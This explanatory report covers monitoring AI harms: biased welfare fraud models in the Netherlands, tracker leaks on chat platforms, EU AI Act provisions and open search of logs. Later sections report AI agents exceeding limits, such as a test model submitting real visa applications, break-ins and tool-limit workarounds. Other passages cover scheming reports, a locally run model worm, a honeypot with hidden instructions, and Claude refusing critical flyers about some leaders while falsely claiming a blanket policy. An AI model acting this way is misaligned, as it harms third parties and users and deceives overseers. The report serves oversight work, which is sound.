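| Free expression | How often the system refuses the same request about different topics and countries | A system that refuses everything shows no gap |

Appeal results alone don't show how often decisions are wrong, because the people who appeal are not typical. Suppose an office cuts 10,000 people's benefits, 200 of them appeal and 120 win. The office could report that appeals reversed only 1.2% of its decisions, and a critic could report that 60% of appeals succeeded, but neither figure is the error rate. If an independent reviewer checked a random 500 of the 9,800 decisions that nobody appealed and found 50 mistakes, about 980 more people would have wrongly lost money.

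### An example of unequal errors

Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag possible fraud among 12,000 claimants in two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Guilty of fraud | 200 | 40 |
| Guilty and flagged | 100 (50%) | 20 (50%) |
| Innocent | 9,800 | 1,960 |
| Innocent but flagged | 900 (9.2%) | 380 (19.4%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 10% | 5% |

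An innocent person in group B is about 2.1 times as likely to be flagged as one in group A, even though the software catches half the fraud in each group. A manager who looked only at detection would miss this difference. The software flagged 380 innocent people in B, but at group A's rate it would have flagged about 180. Chance is a poor explanation, since the gap is about ten percentage points and its margin of error is about two. More fraud in group B can't explain it either, because the fraud rate is 2% in both groups.

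Real offices rarely know who is innocent, because they mostly investigate the people they flag. To fill in this table, somebody would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claimants. Those investigations are intrusive, so the sample should be no larger than is needed to answer the question, and the checks should be the mildest that work.

A court would still ask whether a legally protected trait, such as ethnicity, separates the groups. It would also ask what being flagged involves, since a request for a bank statement is a smaller burden than a home visit. If the software applies a neutral-looking rule that puts one group at a disadvantage, EU law generally lets the office justify the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. If removing one variable cut the wrongful flags in group B to 200 and the software still caught 19 of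 the 40 frauds, the office would struggle to show that the variable was necessary.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the 2010s the Dutch tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It made many of them repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. It used a machine learning model to select some of the parents, and abandoned the model after the scandal broke in 2019. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* notes that it is still unclear how large a role the model played, and that the Dutch data protection authority criticised the model for taking into account whether a claimant was a Dutch national.

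Several people and institutions had warnings years before the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

| Who held the warning | What they knew | Why it didn't stop the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Parents and their lawyers | From 2014, the office was stopping benefits without explaining properly why | Each saw only a few files |
| The courts | Parents were appealing against huge repayments | Judges ruled case by case, and until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing repayments |
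| A legal adviser at the tax office | In March 2017 she advised that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents | Her managers didn't follow the advice, and parliament did not see her memo until 2020 |
| The National Ombudsman | In August 2017 he criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families | His report covered one investigation, and he couldn't compel the office to act |

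Nobody had the job of putting these warnings together. The Ombudsman knew of a group of families with the same complaint, and the adviser had written a legal analysis that supported them, but it stayed inside the office. It was July 2020 before the data protection authority published its finding that the office had used nationality unlawfully.

A monitor that relied on successful appeals would have missed the problem too, because the courts applied the same harsh rule as the tax office. It would have done better to track how many families lost their whole benefit, how large their original mistakes were and whether they got a specific reason. To detect discrimination, it would also have needed rates by nationality, which only the tax office's records could supply.

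### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Some only had to send documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists working with WIRED and other partners, spent nearly two years getting the model and its code. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included them, without names, in the source code of some charts it sent. The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, languages spoken and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

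The journalists ran two tests, counting the top 10% of scores as high risk, as the city did. They first compared how often real groups in the training data, such as parents and non-parents, scored as high risk. They then made copies of the data, changed one trait for everybody in each copy, and ran the copies through the model. If the scores change when everyone is recorded as a parent, parenthood itself must be affecting them.

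Parents' share of the high-risk group was 1.7 times their share of the data. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the share of people scoring as high risk rose only from the normal 10% to about 10.9%. Most of the parents' overrepresentation therefore came from traits that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Language by itself had a larger effect than having a child. When the journalists gave everyone poor Dutch, about 2.2 times as many people scored as high risk as when they gave everyone good Dutch. The profile of a migrant mother, which combined several traits, was more than five times as likely to score as high risk as the profile of a single Dutch man.

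This is strong evidence of how the model treated people, but not of how often it was wrong about each group. The journalists didn't have the results of the investigations, so they couldn't test whether young people, for example, broke the rules more often. Even those results could have misled them, since investigators find more fraud wherever they look harder. Age was the model's most important variable, but only 52 people in the training data, or 0.4%, were under 27, compared with about 7% of recipients.

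The model also wasn't very good at choosing people to check. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks found a violation, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases, so checks on people the model chose would find one in about 32% of cases and nothing wrong in the other two-thirds.

Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the code it wrote to check whether some groups were over-represented. The city says that other internal assessments found bias that it couldn't remove. Outside auditors found that recipients had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to the WIRED story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Without knowing this, recipients were in no position to complain. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 and later accepted that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

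### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, while prompting fewer investigations and showing less bias than caseworkers. It used only 15 variables, none of them a protected trait such as gender or ethnicity.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an unusual audit in which journalists designed the tests and the city ran them, because privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. The city returned totals for eight demographic splits, and the journalists had to trust those figures. The city couldn't reproduce all of its own earlier results, but the journalists found no sign that it had altered anything.

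The first version of the model gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against people without Dutch citizenship, and the last suggests bias against Dutch citizens. Both can be true because the groups differ in the share of applications that caseworkers thought worth investigating, which the figures imply was 47% for Dutch citizens and 60% for the others. When these rates differ, a model that makes mistakes can't treat the groups equally on all three measures: the share of real cases it catches, the share of other applications it wrongly flags, and the share of its flags that are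 right, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most.

Amsterdam chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That is a reasonable choice for people who face a home visit, but the third row is more useful to an innocent applicant who wants to know their own risk. Every row also depends on the caseworkers' judgement. If they were too suspicious of foreigners, some of the 60% were innocent, and the model's errors against that group were worse than the table shows.

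The city then gave more weight in the training data to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who hadn't. On past applications, this nearly removed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city hadn't tried to correct.

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the new version on all incoming applications, and the bias reversed. Dutch citizens were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. Investigations mostly increased, but the chance of an investigation finding something hardly changed. The city shelved the project that November.

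Lighthouse Reports attributed the extra flags to a risk threshold that the city had probably set too low, but it could not explain the reversal. Because the model had replaced the caseworkers' first check, nobody could compare the two over the same months. The city could have made that comparison possible by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers. Still, Amsterdam measured the bias in real use and stopped using the model within months, which is a good outcome for monitoring.

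### Testing without data on protected traits

Leaving protected traits out of a model doesn't stop it from discriminating, as the first version of Amsterdam's model shows. It can also make discrimination impossible to detect, because a monitor can't compare error rates by ethnicity if nobody recorded ethnicity. Companies and public bodies often have good reasons not to record these traits. People may fear how an office will use the information, and EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation.

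In July 2026 the European Union relaxed this restriction for bias testing. A new Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers and deployers use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would do. They must secure the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. They may not give other parties access, so an independent monitor can't use the article to obtain the data. The monitor can ask the holder to run its tests, as the journalists did in Amsterdam, but Article 4a doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias.

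Monitors can also infer a trait from a proxy, such as a person's name, language or neighbourhood. Errors in the proxy usually make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. In the earlier example, the flag rates for innocent people were 9.2% in group A and 19.4% in group B. Suppose 30% of the people a proxy places in group B really belong to A, and 5% of those it places in A really belong to B. The measured rates would be 9.7% and 16.3%, so the gap would shrink from about ten points to under seven. If the model itself uses the proxy, the measured gap can instead be too large. Rotterdam's model directly penalised people for speaking poor Dutch, so a comparison by language might exaggerate the difference between ethnic groups.

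Testers can change a trait and rerun the model, as in Rotterdam, without knowing anyone's real ethnicity. However, this measures only the effect of the variable they change, so it would have missed most of the difference between parents and other people.

For an office's most serious decisions, the best approach is probably to ask a random sample of people to tell a trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, their ethnicity. The third party could then match the answers to decisions and publish only totals. Some people will refuse, and the sample may be too small to show much about, for example, disabled women from one minority. Between surveys, a monitor that knows each group's share of the population can apply the sequential test to incoming complaints to check for over-represented groups.

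### Refusals to criticise governments

Free expression is easier to test from outside, because a monitor can send the same request many times and change only the country. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of this kind, run in March 2026 on ten models from six companies. The board, which Meta funds, included a Meta model and says Meta had no role in the research.

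The study covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). It used four targets in each place, such as the leader or the government in general. Each model received seven requests about each target, five times each. Of the 14,000 attempts, 13,524 produced an answer. Software classified each answer as a refusal or not, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

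| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justify or satirise violence against the authorities | 94% | 92% |

The models differed widely. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers and poems, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of those about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Claude wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles all five times it was asked for each, but never wrote one against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. Some of its refusals included the false claim that it didn't target any political leader.

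The gap in refusals between restrictive places and others is real for these prompts, but its size is uncertain because only ten places are involved, and more repetitions can't change that. In the board's statistical analysis, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, with a range from 2.75 to 27. Local law can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan protects free speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate.

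The board doesn't know the cause, and some possibilities are more troubling than others. A company may have given in to government pressure, or a model may have learned from its training data that criticising the Thai king is dangerous. When models advised against protesting, they mentioned risk in 57% of their explanations for restrictive places and 12% for permissive ones. That caution might protect someone in Bangkok, but the board sent its requests from Australia, where such a flyer is legal.

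A refusal also does not clearly violate anyone's rights, because human rights law mainly binds governments and the user can still write the flyer or try another chatbot. The board argues that companies also have a responsibility to respect rights, and that a refusal built into a widely used model affects every product that relies on it. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, goes further and classifies the findings as a human rights violation. The evidence better supports the board's claim of a serious risk.

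The study tested models through developer interfaces, with the cloud hosts' extra filters turned off, so chatbot users may get different answers. It also tested only in English. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate university study in which ChatGPT said China isn't generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but said this depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. Anyone who monitors this regularly should therefore repeat the requests in several languages.

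### Chat platforms that leak conversations

Privacy violations are among the hardest rights violations for users to notice. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the traffic a browser sends while someone uses a chatbot, in *Penny for Your Prompts*. In May 2026 they opened accounts on 42 chat platforms, 25 general and 17 for health, law or education. They typed preset prompts, moved between conversations and recorded every outgoing request. They then searched the requests sent to advertising and analytics companies for their prompts and the titles the platforms had given the conversations.

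Half of the platforms (21) sent conversation titles to these companies, and nine sent prompts word for word. The usual cause was tracking code, carried by many websites, that reads the title of each page. On a shop's site that title might be "Men's running shoes", but on a chat platform it summarises what the user asked, and the code sends that summary to Google or Meta. The prompts leaked by health platforms included one about anxiety and trouble sleeping, and legal platforms leaked details of immigration status.

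The researchers also checked whether a recipient could identify the user. On 15 of the 21 platforms, at least one company received both the user's email address, sometimes scrambled, and something from the conversation. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent both in the same request to Meta and ByteDance.

The study shows that the data left the platforms, but not what the recipients did with it. Bekos and colleagues tested from the eastern United States and accepted all tracking, so the results may differ for a European who declines it. They also didn't test mobile apps or paid accounts. Because the 21 platforms range from ChatGPT to small specialist sites, the result doesn't mean that half of all users were affected.

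Even so, this test is among the easiest ways to monitor effects on rights, since it requires no data from the company and no complaint from a user. It can also lead to quick fixes. ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers before the researchers submitted their paper, and TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers reported the problem. Platforms can add new trackers at any time, so a monitor could rerun the test every few months.

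### Articles 27 and 77 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, this requirement applies to public authorities, and to organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or set insurance prices. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected, and the specific risks to them. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must notify the authority that supervises the market, and update the assessment when any of this changes.

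The EU's July 2026 amendments kept these rights assessments but let deployers reuse parts of the data protection assessments they already have to write, which saves work where the two overlap. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that this could narrow the rights assessments to data protection. A benefits office could then explain carefully how it stores claimants' data but hardly consider whether it investigates the wrong people.

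An assessment before use also has the limits of any pre-release test. In May 2023 Amsterdam could truthfully have reported that reweighting had nearly removed the bias against non-Western applicants. A useful assessment would therefore name the measures the deployer will track, such as wrongful flags by group, and the result that would lead the deployer to stop using the system.

Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain the documents that the Act requires companies to keep on high-risk systems, if they need them for their work. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether a breach has occurred, the bodies can ask the market authority to organise a test of the system. Since the amendments, they have to request the documents through the market authority instead of directly from the company, and the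 authority must respond without undue delay. EDRi thinks the change weakens or complicates the safeguard. It adds a step, though the European Union notes that these bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly.

The two articles apply from different dates. The EU postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 27, which now takes effect on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. In *AI Omnibus*, ECNL, a group that campaigns for civil society, opposes the delay and expects providers to rush systems that don't comply to market before the deadline. Providers have a reason to do this, because systems on the market by then get a grace period as long as their design doesn't change significantly.

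Article 77 is outside the postponed part, so on a natural reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. Rights bodies can request little under it for now, because companies don't yet have to produce most of the documents it covers. Independent monitors can't use Article 77, but they can send their evidence to an equality body and ask it to act under existing discrimination laws.

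## Finding behaviour nobody thought to ask about

Monitoring for a specific harm finds only that harm, so a monitor should also spend some time on open search, which means going through conversations, posts and logs without a particular harm in mind. Journalists tested Rotterdam's fraud model for bias because they already suspected that such models were biased. But in early 2026 nobody had a reason to count how often an AI model applies for a visa, and one of Anthropic's test models applied for one 20 times that year.

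### How Clio sorts conversations

Companies are in the best position to do open search on chatbots, because they hold all the conversations. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose. Dai and colleagues describe its aim as finding "unknown unknowns" in how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues set out the method in *Clio* (2024):

1. **Extract features.** A language model reads each conversation in a large sample and notes certain features, such as what the user wanted and in which language. It has instructions to leave out personal details.
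2. **Group.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then puts each conversation in the group with the nearest centre.
3. **Summarise.** A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short description. It also arranges the groups under broader headings.
4. **Remove small groups.** Clio drops any group with too few users or conversations, because its description might identify someone. A model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
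5. **Review.** Analysts browse the descriptions and look into the surprising ones. When they suspect abuse, authorised staff can trace a group back to the accounts behind it.

To test Clio, the researchers generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In practice, it revealed a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless on its own. It also showed that Anthropic's existing safety filters had wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players for discussing combat.

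The 94% shows that Clio sorts common topics well, which is easier than finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something odd in one conversation in 100,000. A sample of a million would contain about ten cases. If they formed their own group, Clio might drop it for being too small. More likely, k-means would put them in a much larger group, such as "help with government forms", and the description would cover only what most of that group had in common.

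Clio also requires someone to choose which features to extract. Grouping conversations by what users asked for reveals new uses of the chatbot, but not necessarily new behaviour by the chatbot. An analyst could look for new behaviour by having the model note anything the chatbot did that the user hadn't requested, and then grouping the conversations by those notes.

### Later studies of chat logs

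Companies have since published several studies that use software to analyse large numbers of conversations. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that 2.9% of Claude conversations involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship. That September, Chatterji and colleagues reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. People were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so 1.9% is roughly 340 million messages a week.

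*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Users tended to rate the more worrying conversations more highly, so thumbs-up ratings would have been a poor way to find them.

Clio's safeguards rely on a model following instructions and on minimum group sizes, neither of which gives a mathematical guarantee. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed a similar system, Urania, that adds random noise to limit how much any single conversation can affect the results. The noise strengthens privacy but makes rare topics harder to detect, which somewhat weakens open search.

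The company still controls what the public learns. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing results that don't flatter it, but an outsider who reads its reports can't tell which groups it found but left out. A monitor could ask to choose some of the features itself and to see the full list of groups above the minimum size. The method is public and programmers have released free versions of it, so if the company refuses, the monitor can run it on donated conversations, though these would be a much smaller and less typical collection.

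### What Reddit users were posting in 2024

A monitor without access to logs can study public posts instead. In a 2026 study, Dai and co-authors analysed posts on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum about the chatbot. They report that posts describing therapy, companionship or emotional support appear to have increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have noticed the increase almost as it happened.

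Eleven months later, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. With that head start, a monitor could have prepared a question about emotional support, along with test conversations to run on each new version.

The posts could not show how many people used ChatGPT in this way. If the share of posts about emotional support triples, use may have tripled, people may have become less embarrassed to discuss it, or one popular post may have encouraged others. The timing also doesn't prove that GPT-4o caused the growth. Separating these explanations requires usage data, which OpenAI has.

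Posts also give a distorted picture of how common each problem is. Suppose a funny fault affects a million people and one in 1,000 of them posts about it, while an embarrassing fault affects 50,000 people and one in 25,000 posts. The first fault produces 1,000 posts and the second produces two, so the first gets 500 times as many posts although it is only 20 times as common. A monitor that ranks problems by number of posts will hardly notice the second, so it should read some of the posts that nobody shared.

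Some posts show what a chatbot can be provoked into saying rather than what it normally says. Dai and colleagues note that during the GPT-4o episode, some users tried to get alarming answers from the model, for example by giving it monologues from unsavoury fictional characters. These posts are useful as informal tests, but a monitor shouldn't count them as cases of harm.

### Faults that people report before software does

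Companies' automated monitors also miss some failures. Yan and colleagues (2025), whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, studied four years of failures in live service at one large provider. They found that people reported 38.3% of the failures in generative AI cloud services.

These incidents include ordinary service failures such as outages, so the figure doesn't measure the share of harms to people that software misses. That share could well be higher, because software that measures speed and error rates can detect when a server stops responding but not when it sends fluent, dangerous medical advice.

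AI companies use other software to check content. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers. Fast filters screen messages as they pass, slower classifiers recheck whatever the filters flag, and other programs review collected logs from time to time. The last layer has the best chance of finding a new kind of failure because it can compare many conversations. But each layer can check only what reaches the company. Signs of a single failure may be spread across a cloud host, an app developer and a customer, and harm that builds up slowly may be visible only to the person affected.

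Adding more alarms is only a partial answer, because someone has to check them. If a classifier produces 2,000 flags a day and each takes three minutes to check, that is 100 hours of work a day. Staff under that pressure are likely to clear familiar flags quickly and have little time left for strange ones.

### The model that applied for visas

Monitoring is even harder for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing websites, running code or submitting forms. The person affected may be a website owner who doesn't know the agent exists.

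In 2026 Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, as Hoefer recounts. It submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them and said nobody had hacked its systems.

Anthropic discovered the visa applications in late September by reviewing transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The company told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day.

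Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the behaviour it found into four categories. Models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

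The public learned the agency's name and the number of applications from an unnamed State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). In its report, Anthropic said only that a model had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and that some of the cases it described involved federal, state and local government websites.

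### How earlier searches missed cases

Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, and it found three break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed another set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The missed set contained a fourth break-in, from January.

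Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

This result, published on 9 September, is consistent with the later discovery of the visa applications, because filling in a public form isn't a break-in and Anthropic considers it much less severe. But a search with a definite target is not open search, even if it covers 481 million transcripts. A reader of the September report could easily have concluded that Anthropic's models had done nothing else of interest on the live internet.

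The METR episode also suggests an easy way to improve a company's own search. Staff found the missing transcripts because they had to assemble records for an outsider. A monitor could require a full inventory of a company's tests every few months, showing which ones had internet access and how the company knows.

### Logs an outsider would have needed

The records of the visa applications were split between Anthropic and the State Department. An investigator would want these:

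| Record | Holder | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions and permissions | Anthropic | Whether it was allowed to use the live internet, and for what |
| Every action, with the time, web address and data sent | Anthropic | That the practice form failed and the model submitted the real one |
| The model's written reasoning | Anthropic | Whether it seemed to know that the form was real |
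| The model version and any changes to the test | Anthropic | Why there was one application in May and 19 in August |
| The applications and the website's access log | State Department | That the applications arrived, and when |

The last row is the only check on the company's account. An investigator could match the times in the two sets of logs to confirm that there were 20 applications, not 40. The State Department's records alone would probably have looked like the work of a few careless applicants who gave up halfway.

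Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. An investigator should therefore treat a model's written reasoning as evidence that may be misleading, and give more weight to the record of what the model did.

Investigating an incident gets more complicated when one agent hands work to others. Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents' memory systems may not keep enough information to trace what happened. If every task had an identifying number that passed from agent to agent, an investigator could at least connect a submitted form to the instruction that started the chain.

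### Collecting agents' behaviour from public posts

Users of agents also post about them, often with a screenshot of what the agent did. The study *Scheming in the wild* searched X for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals. It gathered more than 180,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026 and identified 698 incidents. Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold over that period.

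Publicity could explain some of that rise, because people who have read about scheming are more likely to notice it and post about it. But posts that discussed scheming in general rose only 1.7-fold, so publicity is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Growing use of agents could still account for much of it, and without figures on use nobody can calculate a rate.

Single posts also need checking, because a screenshot can be fake or can leave out an earlier message in which the user told the agent to misbehave. Staff should ask the poster for the complete transcript, look for instructions that would explain the behaviour, and give the agent the same task several times. Failing to reproduce the behaviour doesn't prove that the post is false, since a model can respond differently each time, but reproducing it is good evidence that it is real.

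### Open-weight models and small agent tools

Anthropic could find the visa applications because the model ran on systems the company controlled. But anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer then receives no logs, can't switch the model off and may never learn what it did.

In their October 2026 memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang argue that reporting rules aimed at the largest developers miss this kind of use. They cite a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto that showed publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that spreads between devices. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. Because the models ran locally, a provider monitoring its own servers would have seen no sign of this activity.

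Small agent tools, which connect a model to a browser, an email account or a company's files, create another gap in monitoring. By early 2026, according to Matias and Zhang, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of them. Half of the downloaded tools were for use in unconstrained environments, and most of those could do things such as browse the web or control a computer. When a tool runs on a commercial model, the provider sees the requests but may not see what the tool does with the answers, and the tool's maker may be a single programmer who does no monitoring.

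Laws such as New York's RAISE Act cover models mainly on the basis of how much computing power and money went into training them. But a cheap model with access to a payment system can do more damage than an expensive one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang therefore want the criteria to include how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can access. They also want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain. This would include far more organisations than current laws cover. Many of those organisations are small, so the reporting would have to be very simple.

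A monitor can download the most popular tools, run them on computers it controls and record what they do without waiting for new laws. It can also read the public pages where users report bugs, and set up decoys. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov describe servers they deliberately made easy to attack. They hid instructions on the servers that a language model might follow but a person or simple program would not, and they timed the replies, because a model usually responds faster than a person typing. In three months they recorded about eight million attempted attacks and identified eight possible AI agents.

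Agents have become much more common since then, so a new trial would probably catch more. But decoys detect only the agents that visit them, so they can't show how many others are behaving well elsewhere.

### A weekly routine

Open search is easy to postpone because no single week seems to need it. A small team could set aside a fixed day each week for the following sources:

| Source | Weekly task |
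|---|---|
| Reports sent to the monitor | Read everything that staff coded as "other" |
| Forums and social networks | Look for topics that are new or growing quickly, and read some posts that got no replies |
| Companies' incident reports and release notes | List unexpected behaviour and new abilities, such as making payments |
| Bug reports for popular agent tools and open-weight models | Find cases in which a tool did something its user hadn't asked for |
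| Teachers, welfare advisers and website operators | Call two or three and ask what has surprised them |
| Donated conversations and agent logs | Read 50 at random, without searching for any keyword |

Random reading is slow but isn't limited by anyone's choice of search terms. Reading fifty conversations a week covers 2,600 a year. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a year's reading has about a 93% chance of including at least one case. If it occurs in one in 100,000, the chance is under 3%, so the team needs the other sources for rare behaviour.

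The team then has to decide what to do with each oddity. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a sequence of checks for governments that a monitor can adapt:

1. **Filter.** Drop the case if AI probably made no difference to it, or if it falls outside the monitor's remit.
2. **Look for emergencies.** The proposal calls for escalation before anyone has confirmed harm if a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if its weights have leaked, or if its developer has lost control of it. A monitor should add cases in which a particular person may be in danger. It should contact the company and the relevant authority the same day.
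3. **Verify.** Get the full transcript or log, and try to reproduce the behaviour.
4. **Compare.** Search earlier cases for anything similar, because an event that looks trivial alone may belong to a pattern.
5. **Decide.** Drop the case, keep it on a watch list or turn it into a monitoring question, and write down why.

The team should turn an oddity into a monitoring question if two unconnected sources describe it, if staff can reproduce it, or if a single credible case caused serious harm. Slow changes need a different rule, because they may never produce a striking case. For example, the team could decide in advance to investigate any chatbot use whose share of forum posts doubles within six months. It should also reread the watch list every quarter, since a later entry may describe the same oddity in different words.

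The visa applications would qualify because staff could try to reproduce them. The question might be, "When AI agents are asked to complete a practice form that won't load, how many times per quarter do they submit the real form instead?" To test this safely, the monitor could build a practice form and a decoy of the real one, then give popular agents 300 varied tasks. If no agent submitted the decoy, the monitor could be 95% confident that the rate on tasks like these was below about 1%.

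## Establishing causes and securing remedies

A server log can show that an AI agent submitted a form on a real website, but causes are harder to establish when a person is harmed. Someone who stops taking their medication after weeks of talking to a chatbot might have stopped anyway, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the chatbot.

An investigator has to ask separately whether the system caused harm in a particular case and whether it raises the rate of harm in general. The answers can differ, because a chatbot could talk 100 people out of suicide and still contribute to another person's death.

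Evidence that a product raises the rate of a harm may not establish whether it caused a particular person's injury. Suppose a harm happens to 10 in every 100,000 people who don't use a product and to 15 in every 100,000 similar people who do. If the product prevents none of these harms, it causes five of the 15, but there may be no way to tell which five. The chance that the product caused any one of the 15 injuries is then one in three. A court that asked whether the product "more likely than not" caused each injury could dismiss all 15 claims, including the five that were justified.

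### Judging a single case

Drug regulators face the first question whenever a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* describes the categories the centre developed with the national bodies in the World Health Organization's drug monitoring programme. Assessors consider the timing, other possible explanations, what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug and, if known, what happened when the patient took it again. The last column of the table adapts the categories to AI.

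| Category | Main criteria for a drug | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, a plausible response to stopping, and an event specific enough to identify the cause | A scribe writes 50 mg where the recording says 5 mg, and a nurse gives the patient an overdose |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, and a reasonable response to stopping | A man with no history of mental illness adopts a chatbot's delusional claims and recovers after he stops using it |
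| Possible | Reasonable timing, but something else could also explain the event | The same man had also started taking a drug that can cause delusions |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing and a plausible alternative | His delusions began after he took the drug and before he used the chatbot |
| Conditional | More data needed or under examination | The company has the logs but hasn't released them yet |
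| Unassessable | Too little information, or contradictory information, and no way to add to it | An anonymous report says only that AI made somebody ill |

Investigators will rarely be certain that a chatbot caused a harm. Depression and suicide have many causes, and neither has a feature that would show a chatbot contributed. Errors in records are easier to establish because an investigator can compare the record with its source.

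It is rarely ethical to give a patient a suspect drug again, or to send someone back to a chatbot that may have harmed them. But if the company has kept the version of the chatbot that the person used, an investigator can send it the same messages many times. This would show how often it gives the harmful answer, though not how the person would react.

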